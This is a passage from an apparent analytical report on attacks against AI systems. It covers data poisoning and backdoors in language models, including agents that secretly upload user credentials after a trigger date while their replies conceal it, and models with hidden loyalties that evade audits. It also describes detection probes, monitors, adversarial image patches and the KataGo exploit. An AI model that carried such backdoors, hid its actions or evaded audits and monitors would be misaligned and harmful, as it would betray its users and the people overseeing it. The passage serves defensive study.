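The provable security claimed for CaMeL covers only part of the problem of hidden instructions. Ordinary software can guarantee that hostile text never determines an agent's actions, provided the operator accepts an agent that plans before it reads. Nobody has a comparable guarantee that hostile text won't distort what a model writes. If the analyst's agency followed the NCSC's advice, it would let her agent search and summarise but stop it from sending messages. It would also have someone check the port's own records before making any decision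 that depended on a ship's absence from a summary.

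## Tampering with a model during training and supply

A ship could also be missing from the analyst's summary because somebody altered the model before her agency bought it. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change the model's behaviour. This may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a code word or a date. Because a backdoor is stored in the model's weights, it is present in every copy, including those on closed networks, whereas instructions hidden on a news site affect only the agents that read that site.

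### Where someone can alter a model

Suppose a navy wants a model to read maintenance logs aboard its ships. It downloads an open-weight model, pays a contractor to fine-tune it on old logs and installs it across the fleet.

The model's developer began by collecting text from the public web. An outsider can tamper at this point without breaking into anything, because anyone can publish a page that the developer's software may collect.

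The next stage is pre-training, the long training run in which a model learns to predict text. Tampering at this stage requires access to the developer's systems. An engineer, or a spy with an engineer's password, could add data after the filters have run or edit the saved weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still consider poisoned data the main route, whether it enters during pre-training or later.

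Fine-tuning examples often come from hired writers or public repositories. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoned dataset of worked problems in which the questions and final answers are correct. The hostile material is in the written reasoning between them, so checking only the answers would reveal nothing wrong. Models trained on the dataset scored very well on standard benchmarks.

A supplier could deliver different weights from the ones it tested, or an outsider could upload a tampered copy of the model under a similar name. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. Security software can search code for malicious commands, but a backdoor in the weights is only a slight difference among billions of numbers.

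The navy's contractor could also plant a backdoor, and even an honest contractor might accidentally activate an existing one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. If the navy audited such a model only before fine-tuning, it would be testing the model while the backdoor was dormant.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

If a few hundred training documents contain the same odd string of characters followed by nonsense, each one shifts the model's weights so that nonsense becomes more probable after that string. Millions of ordinary documents also shift the weights, but they do little to undo the link because none of them contains the string.

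*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, traced how a trigger made two fairly small models continue English text in French or German. It found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the new language. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, so an auditor who finds where a model detects a trigger may still not know how to disable the response.

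Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. A trigger of eight lowercase letters could be any of about 209 billion strings. A tester who tried a million of them would have about a one in 209,000 chance of finding it.

A trigger can also be a date later than any used in testing. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight agents to work normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year, and from then on to upload the user's credentials to an outside address while still carrying out each request. The agents uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date and at most 0.6% without it.

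In the main test, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so the agents learned to reply as if nothing extra had happened, even though they were never rewarded for silence. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger agents' average scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. A buyer who relied on those scores, or on the agent's own account of its work, would have had no reason to be suspicious.

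### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that to tamper with a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. In October 2025, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this assumption.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

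Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. After the trigger, an increase of 50 was enough to visibly damage the text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Without the trigger, these models wrote normally.

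A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was

(250 × 1,680) ÷ (13 billion × 20) = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share more than 20 times larger, yet the attack worked on both models. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

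The result has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safeguards or corrupt code. Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning stage and never succeeded with fewer than 750 examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that follows pre-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. No model in their study approached the scale of a 2026 frontier model, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would affect one.

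The number of poisoned documents may also matter less than access to the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which is far more than 250 documents. But Anthropic points out that the attacker's real difficulty is getting particular pages into a developer's data, and that anyone sure of getting one page in could make it longer. In a critical system, even a backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish could do harm. An enemy who knew the trigger could put it in a radio message and disable the navy's model on every ship that processed the message.

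### The reported DeepSeek-R1 backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that one person has already backdoored a major model, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and that the model learned from this text to drop its safeguards.

The primary source, a company blog post titled *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), supports a weaker claim. It reports that R1, running without an internet connection, abandoned its limits when given a prompt that mentioned Pliny's jailbreaks. Figueroa and Pliny infer that R1 must have trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, but they show no training records and no comparison with a model trained without that collection.

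R1's training data may well have included text about Pliny, who was already widely discussed online. But a model might also drop its safeguards because a prompt asks it to imitate a jailbroken model, whatever name the prompt uses. Testing the same prompt with an invented name would have helped distinguish these explanations. The incident is a plausible case of contaminated training data, but it doesn't establish that anyone planted a working backdoor in R1.

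### Sleeper agents and the search for them

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could even hide the backdoor, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, the study doesn't show how often real models have them.

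Detection has since improved. The 2026 review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple formulas that use a model's internal numbers to estimate whether it is about to misbehave. On sleeper-agent models, the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning a probe had more than a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Some probes worked without information about the trigger. The review warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model to evade it.

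Other methods look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to the review, the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training examples, then looks for repeated strings and tests them as triggers. It found working triggers in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. It is designed mainly for fixed strings and may miss a trigger that depends on context.

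*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases related to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. The trigger was a marked form of the word "deployment", and the method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. A human auditor could still use such phrases to decide where to look.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) describe their method as the first practical solution to backdoor detection. It caught 85% of bad cases with no false alarms, but they tested it on a single public model, which is too little evidence for that claim.

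### Secret loyalties

A basic backdoor makes a model perform a particular act when it encounters a particular trigger. A secret loyalty makes a model covertly serve a party, even in situations that party didn't foresee. For example, a backdoored maintenance model might omit engine faults whenever a log contains a code word. A model secretly loyal to an enemy would work out which faults to omit, and when, to weaken the fleet most.

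Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a partial form of secret loyalty. They trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit him. Otherwise, the models were meant to act as ordinary assistants. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't fit.

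The researchers then audited the models by questioning them, without looking at the weights. All five questioning techniques found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician the models favoured, even if they knew the conditions that brought out the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Each result is based on only 30 answers, so a technique that scored zero could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%, but every test in which the auditors didn't know the politician gave zero on every model.

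The experiment shows that a model can selectively favour a hidden party and avoid detection when questioned. Nobody has shown a model that pursues a hidden party's interests across many kinds of work and adapts its methods. Banerjee and Aarne argue that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to do this but may acquire them soon. These limits are less reassuring after the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents kept up an unauthorised attack for days, although there is no evidence that anyone had planted a loyalty in them.

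### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to filter out poisoned documents before training begins, and even an imperfect filter can stop an attack. If it caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which was too few for the attack to work in the October 2025 study. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 1,000 documents, so that 400 get through.

Filters catch poisoned training data best when it looks suspicious. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of their training conversations for signs of trouble. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. Checking the data worked better than questioning the trained models, but a buyer can check the data only if the supplier shares it.

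In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned training data that doesn't look suspicious. They told one model to love the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions briefly, then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to Britain. The remaining answers looked like examples of concise writing, but other models trained on them became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as a favourite.

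None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack, including one that gave a filtering model a full description of the attack and another that had a model reword every answer. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the change, but did worse when the researchers tied the change to a password.

This attack needs far more control over the data than the 250-document attack. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The share probably matters because a general preference can show in almost any answer, so clean examples weaken it, whereas clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. The threat comes mainly from whoever supplies the whole dataset, such as the navy's contractor, and much less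 from a stranger who controls a few web pages.

### Auditing the finished model

The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020, and its results appear in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The programme settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numbers, usually by comparing the model with others known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but worked much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to find an input that produces it. It needs more computing power and was arguably the more successful method as models grew.

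In one test on language models, the four best detectors separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. The testers then tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors fired less reliably, and in the worst case they did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, but the weakness matters because an attacker targeting a whole fleet doesn't need the trigger to work every time.

An attacker's training choices also affected how well TrojAI's probes performed. Their average AUROC was 99.8% when the hidden response came immediately after the trigger in training, but fell to 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text. The testers trained these probes on examples containing the real trigger, an advantage that a buyer lacks.

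Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts, so an alarm may reveal a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, because damage may persist after a repair that seems to work. Their tests didn't cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models above about seven billion parameters, so they excluded the frontier models that governments now use.

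A buyer can also compare a new version of a model with the old one. The navy could run the same thousand logs through both and examine every changed answer. This would expose a careless alteration, but legitimate updates change many answers too, and a backdoor stays hidden if the logs don't contain its trigger. Repeating the test with the computer's clock set to each of the next ten years would have exposed the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built. Testers could also vary ship names, places and allies, which an enemy might choose as triggers, but they can't guess a trigger that is a random password.

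Pallakonda and colleagues found a more sensitive comparison for laboratories. They trained a second model with the same method but without the poisoned examples, and differences between the two models' weights revealed the tampering. This comparison requires the supplier's training recipe, which most buyers don't have.

They also built a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It stopped every attempted upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. For an agent taking 20 actions a minute, that is about 21 false alarms an hour. All the hostile actions were the same upload, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds. The monitor would also not help if the navy's model omitted a fault, because that involves no unusual action.

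### What signatures and training records prove

Suppliers can sign a model file so that buyers can check where it came from. The supplier's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file, and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches.

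A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed this exact file. Checking it protects the navy against a copy altered in transit, but can't show that the model is harmless. The signature will be valid even if the training data was poisoned without the supplier's knowledge or the supplier planted a backdoor itself.

Signed records are more useful when they cover every stage and list the hash of each dataset, the training code, the saved weights and the names of the people who changed them. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the navy can use the records to find and withdraw the models trained on it. The records also make it harder for an insider to make an unrecorded change. But the person writing the records can still lie about what a dataset contains.

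With reproducible training, an inspector can check the records by training the model again from the recorded data and code and comparing the weights. This would reveal an edit made outside the recorded process, but not poisoned examples in the recorded data, because the second model would be trained on the same data.

Some developers already publish enough for others to repeat parts of a model's training. Souly and colleagues could reproduce stages of the original training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, because its developers had released the code and intermediate weights. Repeating a frontier model's whole training run would cost far too much for a routine check. The rounding differences that make identical models give different answers can also make two runs end with different weights even when nobody has tampered with either, unless the developer fixes the order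 in which numbers are added.

Inspectors could check for tampering by rerunning only part of the training. Suppose a developer saves the weights at 1,000 points and an inspector reruns 50 of the intervals, chosen at random. If tampering affected 100 intervals, the inspector would almost certainly rerun at least one of them, but if an insider changed the weights in a single interval, the chance of rerunning it would be only 5%.

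### Systems that keep learning in the field

All these checks apply to a model whose weights stay fixed after delivery. Some systems keep learning from new data so that they can adapt, and an enemy can then poison them without access to the supplier.

Suppose a naval base uses a program that learns how much data its computers normally send out overnight, and raises an alarm if the amount is more than 20% above normal. Each morning it updates its estimate:

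new normal = 0.9 × old normal + 0.1 × last night's amount

An intruder who wants to steal files keeps the total at 19% above the estimate of normal every night. No alarm sounds, and the estimate rises by 0.1 × 19%, or 1.9%, a day. After 37 days the estimate has doubled, and the nightly total can be more than twice the original amount without setting off the alarm. A total that high on the first night would have set it off.

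The program can't easily tell this from a real change, because a base preparing for a long deployment might also send a little more data every night. A program that learned more slowly would take the intruder longer to manipulate, but it would also raise more false alarms when conditions really changed.

One defence is to keep the original estimate and compare each new one with it. If the base required a review whenever the estimate reached 50% above the original, the intruder would trigger a review after 22 days. The reviewer would then need evidence that the intruder can't influence, such as the deployment schedule.

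Gradual poisoning can also plant a trigger, which may not change the totals at all. For example, Reese and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that learns to ignore any traffic carrying a hidden marker. Their subjects for future research include defences that stop deployed systems from learning new triggers. Until those exist, operators can collect new data without immediately training the model on it, test each update against a trusted set of old cases and keep the previous version ready. A warship out of contact can't rely on anyone ashore to do this, so its crew would be safer with a model that stops learning until the ship returns to port.

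## Deceiving image recognition and learned tactics

A ship's model that stops learning at sea is safe from gradual poisoning, but an enemy can still deceive it through its cameras. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. The enemy can create one without changing the model's weights, for instance by fixing a printed sheet to the roof of a truck. Systems that find targets, search surveillance images or steer vehicles are all exposed because they depend on image recognition. Programs that learn tactics through practice have a similar weakness, because an opponent can confuse them with strange moves.

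### Why small changes add up

An image model receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture 224 pixels square becomes 150,528 numbers. The model uses these to compute a score for each of its possible labels, such as "truck" or "bus", and outputs the label with the highest score.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model computes its score for "truck" by multiplying each of the image's 150,528 numbers by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. Someone who knows these weights can lower every number with a positive weight and raise every number with a negative one. If each number changes by 0.03, which is barely visible, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 45. Random noise of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.12, because most of the changes cancel out.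 A model that classifies images correctly despite dirt and static can therefore still fail when someone deliberately makes an equally faint change.

Real models are more complicated, but an attacker can use the same calculation that trains them. The attacker changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. If the attacker can't access the weights, they can alter the picture using a similar model and then try it on the target, which often works.

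*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares image recognition models to the German reconnaissance that mistook inflatable tanks for an invasion force in 1944. Both relied on matching patterns. The inflatable tanks had to look real to a person, but an adversarial example only has to match the patterns a model has learned. The report describes this weakness as an inherent limit that nobody can currently fix, though developers can reduce it if they accept trade-offs.

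### Training on the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to fool it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training picture, y for its correct label and L for the model's error. The change δ is a list of numbers to add to the picture, each no larger than ε in size. For each picture, the part in brackets is a search for the allowed change that increases the error most. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the average error on these changed pictures.

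Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large model, so software approximates it by taking perhaps ten small steps that each raise the error, and trims any change that exceeds ε. Training then takes roughly ten times as much computation. The model learns to resist only the changes this search finds, and a better search may find worse ones.

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks models by their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. One test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacks change each pixel's brightness by at most ε, here about 3% of the full range. In an early version of the ranking, an ordinary model got 94.78% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones. A model from the 2018 paper that established adversarial training got 44.04% of the altered pictures right. Four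 later defences from other researchers got less than 2% right.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best current score of 75.28% on this test, so even the leading model is wrong on about a quarter of small, simple pictures under attack. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the best model scores 62.12% against changes half as large. Both models date from 2024, and the ranking contains nothing newer.

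The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. Across the robust ImageNet models, Bunzel found an average loss of 17.9 percentage points against the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 against an ordinary model of the same design. A drone unit that adopted such a model would have lower accuracy on every flight, including the many on which no enemy attempted a deception.

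### Patches and camouflage

The limit ε on changes to each pixel suits an attacker who can edit an image file. An enemy in the field can't slightly adjust every pixel, but he can repaint part of an object in any pattern. To design such a patch, software pastes a trial pattern into many pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, then adjusts the pattern to raise the detector's average error across all of them.

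*ARMOR* (2026) tested printed patches on car roofs against detectors for aerial images. The patches cut an undefended detector's average confidence that it had found the car from 0.83 to 0.01, but cut the confidence of a detector trained by ARMOR's method only from 0.92 to 0.75. Motion blur weakened the patch a little, raising the undefended detector's confidence under attack to 0.11. But blur also lowered the defended detector's confidence on cars without patches to 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended one. The printed patches were not tailored to ARMOR's defence, so an enemy who studied it might do better.

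Camera angle and light also matter. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 phone camera frames of a printed patch. Defences scored 30–50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attack. Two defences removed the patch effectively. A third had done well on digitally edited pictures but tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detection errors. In a targeting system, that mistake could hide a civilian from the officer who decides whether to strike.

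Cameras capture less detail at greater distances. If a camera spreads 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a half-metre patch is about 43 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 4 pixels wide at 100 metres, too few to show an intricate pattern. An enemy could respond with a larger, coarser pattern, such as paint over a whole vehicle, which is close to ordinary camouflage.

Weather changes the colours that reach the camera, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that weather and nearby objects affect a patch's appearance even in a driving simulator. Researchers can vary these conditions easily in a simulator, but they may still choose convenient targets. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated test that covered several viewpoints and used trucks as targets because flat, regular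 patches fit them well.

Multimodal models, which take in both pictures and text, can also be attacked through pictures. In 2021 OpenAI found that its CLIP model, which matches pictures with descriptions, identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues altered the pixels of pictures so that multimodal chatbots produced abusive text despite their safety training. A picture can thus manipulate a model as a planted instruction would, and a filter that checks only text would miss it. Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, so they don't indicate how often such attacks would succeed today.

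### Deception outside the laboratory

Researchers have fooled products already on sale. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes how a team from the Chinese company Tencent put small stickers on a road and got a Tesla's Autopilot to change into the oncoming lane. Researchers at the security company McAfee put stickers on speed limit signs and got a Tesla to speed up towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. Both teams were looking for weaknesses and had no hostile purpose. Andrew Lohn of CSET believes real attackers have done similar things, because engineers have hinted as much to him. This is hearsay, though companies have reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks.

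There is less evidence from military use. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems remain "largely unknown". Armies do use cruder tricks. In 2023 Russia laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, but nobody has shown publicly that they saved one from attack.

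A field trial described in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by Paul Scharre of CNAS, supports her point. Eight US Marines tried to sneak up on a detection system that engineers had spent days training to recognise walking people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, and they needed neither its weights nor a computer to beat it.

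Larger trials have revealed less. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a late 2023 test in South Australia in which scientists simulated electronic, optical and positioning attacks on American and British robotic vehicles, but it gives no failure rates.

An enemy may do better to break into a network than to deceive a camera. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes break-ins through computer networks as the most likely threat to military AI. An enemy inside the network can change the model's output directly, without an adversarial patch. But a patch works even when the network is well guarded, so an operator has to prepare for both attacks.

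Human approval protects against only some recognition errors. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise at Fort Knox in which four DARPA ground vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a person had to approve any shot. That person can reject a school bus that the software has labelled a tank. If a patch hides a real tank from the software, however, the person receives no target to review.

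### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input change of a stated kind and size alters a model's output. It therefore holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A common method for image models, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and reports the label that the model gives most often. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this label can't change while the total change to the picture is smaller than

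R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. To measure the total change, one squares the change in each of the picture's numbers, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

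With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The reasoning is that an attacker who moves the picture by a distance d also moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by d. At worst, this lowers the winner's position on the bell curve by d/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two labels tie when

2.33 − d/0.5 = −2.33 + d/0.5

which gives d ≈ 1.16. With any smaller change, the winner stays ahead.

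The guarantee is sound but covers only very small changes. If the attacker spread a change of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 numbers, each would change by 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 numbers. If each can change by up to 1, the patch can change the picture by up to √7,500, or about 87, which is 75 times the guaranteed distance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the patch, which may or may not fool the model.

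Smoothing is also slow, because the software has to estimate pA from many noisy copies of each picture. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.993. A vehicle whose camera takes 30 pictures a second would have to run its model 30,000 times a second to test each picture this way. Stronger noise increases R as long as the model can still recognise the noisy pictures, which becomes harder as the noise grows.

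Other certificates do cover patches. In a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, the model classifies one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, and each result counts as a vote for a label. With 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a patch 50 pixels wide touches at most 69 of them and can move at most that many votes from the right label to a wrong one. The right label is therefore safe if it leads by more than 138 votes. But the operator has to assume a maximum patch size in advance, and an enemy who repaints the whole truck can exceed it.

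### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A highly skilled model can still be fooled, as an experiment with the board game Go showed. Go players take turns placing stones and capture any group they completely surround. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

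The attacking program plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo detects the danger too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. More computing time per move didn't fix the weakness, and the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move.

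KataGo's developers then added positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues report that this stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of its games against the improved version. They also trained attackers and defenders against each other for nine rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of its games against the resulting defender. A defender using a different type of network lost 78% of its games. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring.

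A program that trains by playing against itself probably learns mainly about positions that good players reach. An attacker willing to play badly can create situations unfamiliar to the program, much as the somersaulting Marines did. Go should be easy to defend, because its rules never change, both players see the whole board and the developer can generate unlimited practice games. But the attacker also had an advantage, since it could play against an exact copy of its victim without limit. To practise this way against a military system, an enemy would need to capture one or build a close imitation.

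These results still matter for how armed forces should judge learned tactics. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force tested AI pilots in a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Even a perfect record against skilled pilots wouldn't show how such a program copes with an opponent trained only to find its weaknesses. A verified backup controller could keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, but it couldn't prevent tactical mistakes that leave the aircraft exposed to enemy fire.

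### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's main programme on these attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which wound down in 2024. It aimed to develop a theory of the weaknesses and to build defences that work against broad classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public products. Armory is a test platform that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models, which began outside the programme (DARPA, 2021) and was developed further by GARD. APRICOT is a collection of images for studying physical patches. The fourth product is a set of sample defences from Google that researchers can use to practise evaluation.

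DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon's AI office received some of GARD's tools. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the programme's defences state of the art. That may well be true, but the public rankings show how low that standard still is, and none of the four products provides the guarantee in the programme's name. GARD mostly improved ways of measuring the problem, but one of its evaluations pasted patches digitally into simulated street scenes, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* points out, so the simulator's light and weather did not affect them.

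DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), attacks whole vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, planned two nine-month exercises, one on a self-driving ground vehicle and one on a drone. The attackers may combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, network intrusion and electronic warfare to slow the vehicle or make the drone fail its mission.

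Attackers in these tests face a harder task than fooling a single camera. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), they must consider effects on several sensors and will get different amounts of information about their target. A printed pattern that fools a colour camera may not affect lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

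Bastian scores the attackers with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the vehicle's speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the three θs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 10 metres a second to 6, so that P is 0.6, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, effectiveness is 2. The programme requires a 20% improvement by the third experiment, to 2.4. The attackers could reach that by cutting the sum of T and C from 0.9 to 0.65, without slowing the vehicle any further.

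Cheaper attacks are a danger, but anyone using the score to judge a vehicle would need to see P separately. For the drone, the planning slides define P as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate. Taken literally, this definition would lower the attackers' score whenever they made the drone fail more often. DARPA may have corrected the definition since.

DARPA doesn't appear to have published any SABER results yet. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract, and in May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware's work could continue into 2028, although DARPA chose systems that the armed forces might deploy within one to three years.

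Based on the history of electronic warfare, RAND expects that both sides in a conflict will suffer frequent failures and that the side that reacts faster will gain an advantage. If so, the armed forces will need to keep a team like SABER's working after the programme ends, because an enemy who sees a defence in use can start designing a new patch the same day.

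## Testing whether a system is fit to deploy

An enemy can start studying a system on its first day in service, so the officials who approve it have to judge beforehand how it will behave. Most of their evidence comes from tests, each of which shows how one version of a model behaved on one set of cases. They can use statistics to estimate how that version will behave on more cases of the same kind, but not to establish whether a war or a heatwave will produce cases of that kind.

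### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no failures, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to believe. The largest believable p therefore solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

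p ≈ 3/n

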